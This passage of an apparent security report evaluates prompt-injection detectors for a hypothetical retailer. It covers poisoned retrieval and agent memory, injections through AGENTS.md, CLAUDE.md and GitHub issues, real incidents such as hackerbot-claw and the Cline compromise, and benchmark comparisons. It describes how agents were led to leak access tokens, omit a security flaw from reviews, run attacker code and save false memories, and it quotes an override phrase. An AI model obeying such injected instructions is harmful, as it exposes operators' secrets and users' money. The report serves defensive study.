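Prompt Guard had little effect at either point. At ingestion, it did stop an older attack that contains an explicit instruction to refuse, the kind of text it was built to detect, cutting the attack's success rate on HotpotQA questions from 87.7% to zero. Li and colleagues also tried a fake-news classifier at ingestion, which reduced refusals to 53.7% on Natural Questions but barely changed them on MS MARCO.

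Screening at ingestion looks slightly better in all three rows, but the comparison isn't fair. At ingestion, the detector read only new uploads, and the search still returned five passages. At retrieval, it read everything the search returned, so it could remove harmless passages and leave the attacker's. Li and colleagues suggest this is why screening sometimes increased refusals.

Ghadamyari and Habibi found a much larger effect of the same kind, though with fake pages instead of injections. For each of 200 questions, they mixed ten genuine passages with twenty clickbait pages written by a language model. Kev recognised most of the fakes, probably by their style, since it had no way to check their facts. Without a filter, the model answered 28% of the questions correctly. When Kev filtered only the ten pages that the search had selected, accuracy was 23%, because it left fewer than one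 page per question on average. When Kev filtered all thirty before the search selected ten, accuracy rose to 83%, one point below the result with no fake pages.

This shows that when an attacker can flood the results, a filter needs to run before the final selection or have spare chunks to replace the ones it removes. If only one of ten retrieved chunks were injected, removing it would leave the assistant with nine, which is usually enough. Both filters ran at query time, so the result isn't evidence that filtering at ingestion is better.

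### Poisoned agent memory

Some assistants write their own documents, short notes about each user called memories, and retrieve the relevant ones in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a false memory through a document that the user asks the assistant to read. At the retailer, a customer might share a web page about her router, and the page might make the assistant note that she wants all refunds sent to a certain account. The assistant would still have that note after she closed the page.

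The attack works only if the assistant writes the memory, a later conversation retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on six models.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing a false preference or belief | 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Writing a memory meant to cause a harmful action | 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97.0% (GPT-5.4) |
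| Retrieving it for a related request | 90% to 98% |
| Acting on it in a related agent task, once retrieved | 60% to 89% |

The writing rates are for models that control their own memory through a tool. The retrieval rates come from a setup in which another language model picked the relevant memories. For unrelated requests, that model picked the planted memory only 3% to 18% of the time. Similarity search was far less selective, returning memories about agent actions for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests, even when it chose just five from a store of 40 to 60.

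Warnings in the system prompt reduced the writing rate, but unevenly. An automatically optimised warning cut the rate of false preferences on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that warning raised it to 64.6%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested document scanners, which are language models that read the document before the assistant does and try to find and delete the passage that plants the memory. The best one, based on Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating that passage. This is promising, but an operator would also need to know how often the scanner deletes harmless text, since it edits what the customer asked the assistant to read.

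The original document is the best place to look for this attack, because it contains an instruction to save something, which the saved memory usually lacks. "The customer prefers refunds to this account" reads like any true preference, so a detector that screens memories at retrieval has the same difficulty as with the false returns policy. Some systems use a separate program to write the memories. The one in this study received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so a check inside that program would come too late to find the instruction. If the retailer's assistant keeps memories, it should store the source of each one, so that when a better detector later flags a document, the retailer can find and delete the memories that came from it.

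## The case for prompt scans in CI/CD

The retailer's AI reviewer reads text that never reaches the support assistant or its document store. The retailer hosts its code on GitHub. When somebody proposes a change or reports a bug, GitHub starts a workflow, which is a set of automated jobs that the retailer has defined in a file. One job runs the software's tests, and another gives the change to the reviewer. The jobs run on a temporary machine called a runner, which often has access to passwords and publishing keys. An injection here can therefore affect the software that the retailer releases.

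Many projects now run agents this way. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, the package that runs Anthropic's programming agent in a workflow.

### Four checks with one name

"Prompt scanning in CI/CD" can mean any of four checks, which read different things.

| Check | What it reads | What it misses |
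|---|---|---|
| Scan of changed files | Prompts, agent instruction files and MCP configuration in a proposed change | Issues, and anything the agent fetches while it works |
| Screen on event text | The title, description and comments of an issue or proposed change | Files in the change, and web pages the agent opens |
| Static rules | The workflow files | The injections themselves |
| Attack tests before release | The application's responses to prepared attacks | Attacks that nobody prepared |

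Scanning changed prompts and running attack tests can improve the support assistant before release. Static rules and the screening of event text protect only the agents inside the pipeline, such as the AI reviewer.

None of the four examines the text that reaches the support assistant after release. The outside seller can rename his router an hour after all the tests pass, and a forum member can post an injection the next day. Only a detector in the running system can examine that text, so a scan in CI/CD can't replace a detector at the gateway, in the host or in the retrieval pipeline.

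### A pull request that adds AGENTS.md

Suppose the retailer publishes part of its shop software as open source and accepts changes from outsiders. A stranger opens a pull request (a proposed change on GitHub) containing a small security module and a new file called AGENTS.md. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads project instructions from files with that name, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md for the same purpose, and Google's Gemini CLI uses GEMINI.md.

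1. GitHub starts the review workflow.
2. A checkout step copies the repository to the runner with the stranger's change merged in, so AGENTS.md is now in the agent's working folder.
3. Codex searches the folders for instruction files and loads AGENTS.md before it reads the proposed change. It treats the contents as instructions from the repository's owners.
4. Codex reviews the change under those instructions and posts a comment.

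The stranger has now written some of the reviewer's instructions, although nobody at the retailer has accepted the change. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, the security module compared secret tokens in a way that could leak them through small differences in response time. According to the instruction file, a separate security team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, although it had reported the same flaw when the file was absent.

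A scan of changed files needs only a file-name rule to detect that an outsider has added AGENTS.md. Judging the contents is much harder, because instructions are expected in such a file and "another team reviews this" would be an ordinary one. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner missed tool descriptions worded as company policy, which pose a similar problem. The retailer would do better to hold every instruction file from an outsider until a maintainer has read it, as mcp-context-protector does with new tool descriptions. This takes little work if outsiders rarely change these files.

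Attackers have already tried prompt injection through pull requests. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an account that claimed to be an autonomous AI agent and attacked at least seven public repositories in February and March 2026. In one repository, it opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of CLAUDE.md with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a fake approval. The workflow loaded the file, but the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the attack and warned the maintainers. It also refused a second version, worded as review guidelines. The workflow gave the model no tools for changing files, so the attack would probably have failed even if the model had followed the instructions.

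MCP configuration is more dangerous, because a local MCP server is a program. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that Claude Code Action enabled every server listed in a project's `.mcp.json` file, even when the file came from a pull request. An attacker could therefore run code on the runner without influencing the model. Version 1.0.74 fixes this by restoring that file and the `.claude` folder from the pull request's target branch, according to *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

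Scanning a stranger's configuration with mcp-scan's successor could also run the attacker's program, because the scanner starts local servers.

Attackers can also place injections outside instruction files. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads them through a library's source code. When a user asked Claude Code or Codex to check the library for security problems, the injections could make the agent run the attacker's code. A scan of only instruction files would miss them. Scanning every changed line would include them, but source code comments often contain instructions to other programmers ("don't remove this check"), so a detector would probably raise many more false alarms.

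### Why the scan has to finish first

GitHub runs the jobs in a workflow at the same time unless one job declares that it needs another. Suppose the scan takes 20 seconds and the reviewer loads AGENTS.md after 10. The scan flags the file, and the retailer's rules block the merge. This keeps AGENTS.md off the main branch, where it would have affected every later review. But by then the reviewer has read the file and may have posted a secret in a public comment.

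To protect the review agent as well, the retailer has to make the agent's job depend on the scan, so that GitHub starts it only after the scan passes. The job also has to check out the exact version that was scanned, because the stranger can push another one in the meantime. The delay hardly matters, since a contributor can wait another 20 seconds for a review.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, gives a timeline of an attack on the company, which uses a language model to scan nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious changes. On 27 February 2026, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request at 5:26:25. A workflow ran the attacker's command at 5:26:42, and the scanner's alert arrived 16 seconds later, at 5:26:58.

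That command failed, but about 18 minutes later the attacker tried again and pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's repository rules kept the commit off the main branch. The attack used a shell command hidden in a file name, not prompt injection, but an AI reviewer would also have started before the scanner did.

Datadog's figures also suggest that waiting for a scan is practical. Only dozens of its weekly pull requests come from outsiders, so it could hold just those until the scan finishes. False alarms are a bigger problem if the scan covers every pull request, since a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100 a week.

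GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a detector after the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default, so an agent that obeys an injection could read secrets and send requests to any address. GitHub therefore gives the agent's job read-only permissions and leaves any changes to later jobs. Before those jobs run, a detection job checks the agent's output and code changes for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

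A detector in this position can catch a leaked key regardless of what text caused the leak. It would probably miss the biased review, because a comment that leaves out a finding contains nothing suspicious. GitHub's product avoids much of the problem because its workflows, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, ignore pull requests from forks by default. Outsiders usually submit changes through forks, which are separate copies of a repository.

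### Injections in issues

Many projects also use an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can usually file. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) described a common flaw in such workflows. The flawed workflows insert the text of an issue or pull request into the prompt of an agent that has access to secrets and tools for changing the repository.

One example was the repository for Google's Gemini CLI. Daelman's company, Aikido Security, made a private copy with test credentials and filed an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent followed them and wrote its access keys into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido found the flaw at at least five Fortune 500 companies, although it had confirmed a way to exploit only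 some of the workflows.

That same month, the makers of Cline, another programming agent, added a workflow with this flaw. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that anyone could start Claude with shell access by opening an issue. The workflow had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache (a store of files that later jobs reuse) with the nightly release job, which held the publishing keys. An attacker could use an issue to run code, plant files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them.

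Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February, then removed the workflow within half an hour. It also tried to replace its publishing keys, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry where it distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, somebody used the remaining key to publish an unauthorised version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline replaced that version after about eight hours.

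In *Clinejection*, Khan reports signs that somebody tampered with Cline's cache around the start of February. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says this isn't certain. The incident therefore shows how far an injection in an issue could have reached, but is weaker evidence that one caused the unauthorised release.

### Screening the text before the agent starts

A detector could read each issue before GitHub starts the agent. False alarms do less harm here than with the support assistant, because a flagged issue only waits until a maintainer sorts it by hand. Nobody needs an answer within seconds, so the retailer can use a slow judge. GitHub also identifies who wrote the text and whether that person belongs to the project, so the retailer can screen outsiders more strictly.

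The wording is harder to assess because bug reports normally contain commands and error messages. When Khan reproduced the attack on Cline, his issue title imitated an error message and asked the agent to install a helper program first. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. A rule that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss this title, though an LLM judge might flag it for giving the agent a task.

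Detectors can also miss text in long inputs. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request description, which is about 22,100 tokens by Isbarov and colleagues' count. A detector that cuts text off after 512 tokens would read only about 2% of a description that long.

The agent may also read text that the detector didn't check. Daelman found that when outsiders can start Claude Code Action, they can almost always get it to leak a privileged token, even if the workflow doesn't insert their text into the prompt, because Claude fetches the text with its own tools. Hamsen and colleagues recommend saving outside text to a file and telling the model to read it from there. By Daelman's account, that wouldn't be enough by itself. It does make screening easier, as long as the detector checks the file and the agent has no tool for fetching anything else, such as a comment posted after the check.

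### Static rules for workflow files

A static rule checks the workflow file, not the issues themselves, for a path by which outside text could reach an agent. Aikido published such rules with its December report. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintAWI, a tool that follows the text through several steps.

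TaintAWI marks every field that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title or a pull request's description, and traces where the workflow sends those fields, including through variables, files and other jobs. It reports a problem if marked text reaches the prompt of an agent that can use tools, or of any model whose output a later script uses to change something. In OpenAI's Codex repository, for example, a workflow put the title and body of each issue into a prompt, and a script then applied whatever labels the model returned.

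TaintAWI drops a report if the workflow effectively restricts who can start the agent. It keeps the report if the only defense is a prompt instruction to ignore injections, because the attacker is trying to override that same prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 potential vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 (95.6%) as exploitable. Of the confirmed cases, 343 were previously unknown. They had reported 187 of those to the maintainers and received 26 replies, and the maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. These results don't show how many vulnerable workflows the tool missed.

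Of the four checks, these rules take the least effort to run. The retailer only has to run them when a workflow changes, and each alarm concerns a workflow rather than one of thousands of issues. They would probably have flagged Cline's workflow, which put the issue title into the prompt of an agent with shell access and let anyone start it. Cline added that workflow 17 days after Aikido published its rules.

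Static rules also have gaps. A rule that traces text into a prompt can miss an agent that fetches the issue itself. Wang and colleagues list event fields as the sources, such as comments, branch names and commit messages, so a workflow that is vulnerable only through AGENTS.md might pass.

### GitInject's attacks on real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to compare these routes in real workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. When the agent finishes, GitInject checks what happened, for example whether a secret appeared in a comment. A language model judges whether a review missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

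The tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), with five runs for each attack and model. The attacks tried to steal credentials, bias a review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, which left 23 combinations to test. Of these, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and each provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

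All 7 combinations that used an instruction file succeeded against at least one model, compared with 8 of the 16 that used event text. The next table shows how many attacks worked on each model, leaving out the billing attack and the tests on Cline's workflow.

| Model | Attacks in event text | Attacks in instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
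| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Isbarov and colleagues compared the same attacks delivered through instruction files and through pull request descriptions, for the seven models that obeyed instruction files. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the attack worked from the file but failed from the description. In the other four, it worked from both.

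They attribute the difference to the agent software, which loads the file as trusted instructions, and argue that the model then can't tell a stranger's file from the owner's. That may be too strong, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 made that distinction in the hackerbot-claw case, where it could see that the file was part of the proposed change. But newer models don't always resist prompt injection, as Gemini 3.1 Pro shows.

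The wording made little difference. Isbarov and colleagues tried ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked from the instruction file and none from the description. The two attacks also worked from instruction files in all five runs on both GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting sites. On Hugging Face, one of them also worked from the description every time.

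The billing attack uses a very long description to keep the agent working. A successful attack cost the repository's owner $1.11, and one that the model refused still cost $0.32. Limiting the description's length before the agent starts would reduce this cost without having to recognise an injection.

On GitHub, all five runs of each attack on the same model had the same outcome, but an attack that failed five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. Isbarov and colleagues also changed one setting in Google's workflow, which made the repository's secrets available when outsiders opened pull requests. Google documents that setting with a security warning, and the results for stealing the API key apply only to projects that have chosen the same setting.

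### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested changes to the workflows against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five harmless review tasks to measure how much the changes impaired ordinary reviews.

| Change to the workflow | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store GitHub's access token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
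| Remove the agent's shell tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete all `.md` files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Token, shell and `.md` changes together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The checkout step normally stores the access token where the agent can read it. Turning this off takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in the test, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses this step. Removing the agent's shell access prevented the credential thefts tested but had no effect on the biased reviews, which don't require running commands.

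Deleting `.md` files stopped every attack that relied on an instruction file, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation. Deletion may not work for long, because providers keep adding new kinds of configuration. Gemini CLI already loads commands from TOML files, which Isbarov and colleagues didn't test. A scan with a fixed list of file names will become outdated for the same reason.

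The author filter stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders, who no longer get an automatic review. The filter only helps if outsiders can't bypass it, and GMO Flatt Security found that they could get past Claude Code Action's own check on who may start the agent. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar effect, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Approval would help most if the maintainer checked for new instruction files first.

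None of these changes detects prompt injection. Isbarov and colleagues mention filtering the text before the agent starts as a remedy for the billing attack, which would add delay and cost, but they didn't test it, so GitInject gives no figure for how many attacks a prompt scan would catch. The retailer should make the free token change first and limit the agent's permissions whether or not it adds a scan.

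### Release tests that imitate tools

Many test suites for agents replace real tools with imitations that return prepared answers. This makes tests fast and repeatable, but the results can be wrong if the imitation leaves out something an attack depends on. To measure this, Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks in GitInject and in three benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu). Of the 69 combinations of attack, model and task they compared, 14 succeeded on real runners.

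| Simulator | Successful attacks judged safe | Failed attacks judged successful | Agreement with GitInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed every successful attack but still had the better overall agreement, because most of the attacks failed. A release test that reports only overall accuracy could hide the same weakness.

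In a typical miss, the model followed the injection and tried to read the file where the checkout step stores the access token. The simulated shell returned nothing because no checkout had taken place, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. On the real runner, the same command returned a working token. AgentDojo also predicted success for attacks that the runner's sandbox or network rules would have blocked.

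These error rates don't apply to release tests in general. Six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison depended on things that exist only on a real runner, so the simulators were bound to do badly. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the three benchmarks weren't designed for CI/CD, and that a simulator that imitated the runner more completely would miss less. The support assistant's tools are simpler, so they may be easier to imitate accurately.

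The retailer could still make a similar mistake by testing with an imitation order server that always returns the same record, with a product name the retailer wrote. Those tests won't show what happens when an outside seller puts an injection in that field. The final tests before release should use a copy of the real order server, with the assistant's real permissions and its detector switched on.

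The tests should use the kind of account an attacker would have. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' experiments, an injection in an error log made Claude replace a released version of the software in all five runs, but the researchers had started those runs from the repository owner's account. When they repeated the attack from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires.

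A live GitInject run usually takes one to two minutes, while a simulated test, which sends a reconstructed prompt straight to the model, takes under five seconds. Isbarov and colleagues used simulated tests to develop attacks and a live run to confirm them. The retailer could run simulated tests on every change and live tests before each release.

A test that makes only a few attempts can also miss an injection that rarely succeeds. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, about one in 400 would succeed, and a release test that made five attempts would have about a 1% chance of catching a successful injection.

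## Whether one detector works at every screening point

The retailer could save money and effort by buying one detector for its gateway, tools, document store and build pipeline. Some vendors advertise this breadth. Microsoft, for example, offers Prompt Shields against both direct injections and those embedded in documents or emails. Critics doubt that one detector can work at all four points. *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, a post by the security company Blue41, argues that most detectors look for linguistic clues and block whatever resembles a known attack, so they miss injections worded as ordinary comments.

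Liu makes a more specific, testable claim that a detector works on text that has the same form as its training data. If so, a detector that does well on customers' messages could fail on order records, even if the attacker's words were the same.

### Replaying known-correct tool calls

In October 2026, Liu published a test of fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on the text that tools return to agents. Liu took the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each of its 97 tasks and ran it without a model or any attack. Recording each result exactly as an agent would receive it produced 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless.

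Liu then planted AgentDojo's standard attacks wherever the benchmark allows them, ran the same calls again, and labelled each result as injected if it differed from the clean run and harmless if it matched. Searching for the attacker's text had failed because AgentDojo converts results to YAML, a format for structured data, which breaks long lines in new places. That search had labelled every result containing an attack as harmless, so correct detections would have counted as false alarms. The main AgentDojo set has 585 harmless and 432 injected results.

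The τ-bench set has 1,533 harmless results from 675 tasks, more than the 165 tasks Yao and colleagues described. It also has 584 injected results, with attack instructions from InjecAgent placed in product names. For BIPIA, Liu used emails, tables and programming answers, 1,200 of them harmless and 2,435 injected. The attacks came only from the half that BIPIA reserves for testing.

### Results on the three benchmarks

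The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm columns cover clean tool results at each detector's default threshold, and the other three columns show detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
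| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the agent benchmarks, and Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did well on both. Horizon-Labs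 came closest to being an all-round detector, but it missed 62% of the BIPIA injections.

False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that raised many on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose was a poor guide to its rate on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the tool results.

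Qualifire's Sentinel showed the reverse pattern, flagging at most 0.9% of tool results on either agent benchmark but 18.2% of a mixed set of web pages, emails and READMEs (the introductory pages of code repositories). If the retailer chose Sentinel for its order server and reused it on its document store at the same threshold, it could lose a large share of its manuals.

### From flagged results to blocked tasks

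ProtectAI v2 has a false-alarm rate of 30.1% per result, but it blocks a larger share of tasks because one false alarm can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks return about 3.5 results each (339 ÷ 97). If errors were independent, about 29% of tasks would avoid a false alarm (0.699^3.5) and the detector would block the other 71%, which is close to the 69.1% Liu measured.

The match is closer than one should usually expect. The same calculation for PIGuard also gives about 71%, but it blocked only 59.8%. On τ-bench, where tasks return about 2.3 results, the calculation gives 92% for ProtectAI v2, but the measured figure was 80.3%. False alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of result, so several fall on the same task.

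The flagged results contained no instructions. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password update. This fits with AgentDyn's tests, in which agents could complete few or no tasks with ProtectAI or PIGuard in place.

Suppose an operator sets the threshold for 1% FPR and one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection. In 10,000 results, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) would raise about 100 false alarms and catch 0.7 injections on average, or roughly 144 false alarms for each injection caught. Horizon-Labs' better detection only reduces that ratio to about 122. A much lower false-positive rate would help far more, but Liu's sets are too small to confirm one. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of the 1,872 clean results from the two agent benchmarks, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.2%, or 20 false alarms in 10,000 results.

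An operator can measure false alarms without any attacks to test with. The retailer could replay a month of order lookups on a clean copy of its database, run each detector on the results and count the customers' tasks that detector would have blocked.

### What the developers trained the detectors on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu searched it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. PIGuard had therefore learned from the same kinds of document and attack as those in BIPIA's test half, but it hadn't simply memorised the answers, because none of the test half's attacks were in the data. When Liu included the training half as well, detection rose only from 95.1% to 97.9%.

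The InjecAgent attacks allow a more direct test of whether form matters. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of tool results. When Liu put the attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it once the surrounding text was different, though with only nine new attacks the comparison could miss a modest benefit.

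Liu searched the five public sources in Horizon-Labs' training data that contain injections in documents or tool results, and found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent. Horizon-Labs still led both agent benchmarks, probably because its developers had trained it on similar structured text.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Liu could audit only these two detectors, which also differ in size and design, and the searches found only exact copies. Wolf Defender's developers haven't published its training data, and they evaluated it on attacks taken from AgentDojo, so its 73.8% deserves more caution than Horizon-Labs' result.

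Like PIGuard, the small detector presented in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) was tested on data that overlapped with its training data. It caught 99.9% of attacks in a Russian-language set, but the paper discloses that at least 27.1% of that set overlapped. Few developers publish the overlap, so a buyer should ask for it.

Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, tested the effect of unfamiliar data more systematically in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Developers commonly train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead took 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, kept one whole dataset out of training each time, and tested on it. The main classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless text, fell from 0.996 to 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

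Another classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack, for instance by the layout of the dataset's emails. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts caused the drop, because disabling the ones he identified barely changed the AUC. His classifiers use a language model's internal activations, so detectors that receive only text may not show a drop of the same size.

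Fomin ran two text detectors from Liu's test on his own data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, while ProtectAI v2 caught 8% and flagged 4.2%.

### The Mozilla.ai comparison

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) shows how a benchmark can mislead a buyer. Mozilla.ai tested ten prompt-injection models on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% in tables. Washington University in St. Louis then reported in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that PIGuard placed first among all the models in the experiment.

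Liu's audit shows that PIGuard had trained on BIPIA inputs, although Mozilla.ai described the task as one that the models weren't built for. The test's harmless prompts were also unsuitable. BIPIA's data contained only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix. This meant every email and table in the test was an attack, so a program that flagged anything formatted as an email or table could have scored perfectly.

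Mozilla.ai reported precision, the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, instead of false-positive rates. PIGuard's precision was 79% on the email test and 88% on the table test. Given the size of each set, this means it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in each test. Precision was higher on the table test only because that test had twice as many attacks.

The comparison is still useful evidence that the form of the content matters, because both tests of each model used the same harmless prompts. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables. For ProtectAI v2, the figures were 58% and 4%. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *PIGuard* describes the model as checking a single user prompt, which is a narrower use than screening documents.

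### Removing markup and declaring the source

If form causes many of the false alarms, changing the form should reduce them. Liu found that removing markup, such as HTML tables and links, cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on READMEs from 24.6% to 5.6%. On AgentDojo's tool results, Liu removed the YAML field names so that PIGuard received only the values. False alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and detection stayed about the same (73.1% before and 74.3% after).

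Sheltron's source label had an even larger effect. When Liu labeled the τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo, it fell from 28.6% to 10.6%. A host can easily supply this label, but a gateway would mislabel any forum posts pasted into the user message.

These changes add almost no overhead, but they don't make an unsuitable detector effective. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at 1% FPR, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Declaring the source even reduced Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at 1% FPR. Removing markup doesn't always help either. Kev, a web page filter by Ghadamyari and Habibi, did better with the HTML left in.

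### Injections that ask for something harmless

A detector's success also depends on what the attacker wants. BIPIA includes task-irrelevant injections, which are instructions to do a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these at a 1% false positive rate. The next best, the first version of Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and no other detector in Liu's test caught more than 20%.

Different detectors did best on the other groups. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections, which change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in Base64. It caught only 16% of the attacks that BIPIA classes as active code attacks. One of the judges, based on Qwen2.5 7B, caught 61% of the active code attacks but only 1% of the task-relevant injections.

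Missing a task-irrelevant injection may or may not be a failure, depending on what the detector is meant to find. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) left BIPIA's harmless requests, such as one to recommend a book, out of a similar test because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. A detector for harmful content can reasonably ignore such a request. A detector meant to find any instruction from an outsider should flag it, because the retailer's assistant shouldn't follow even harmless instructions in a product name. Two products sold as "prompt-injection detectors" may therefore be designed to detect different things.

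Biswas also tested whether a threshold set on one kind of text works on another. Biswas set a threshold for ProtectAI v2 and each of the two Prompt Guard 2 models at a 1% false positive rate on standalone prompts, then applied those thresholds to other attacks, including instructions at the end of BIPIA's emails and tables. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. All three did badly on embedded instructions to encode, reverse or translate the answer.

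The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less, where 1 means the text is certainly an attack. An operator therefore couldn't catch many of them by sending texts with borderline scores to a person. Biswas put the injections at the end of the documents and cut every text off at 512 tokens, so some of the missed injections may never have reached the detector.

### Whether a judge generalises better

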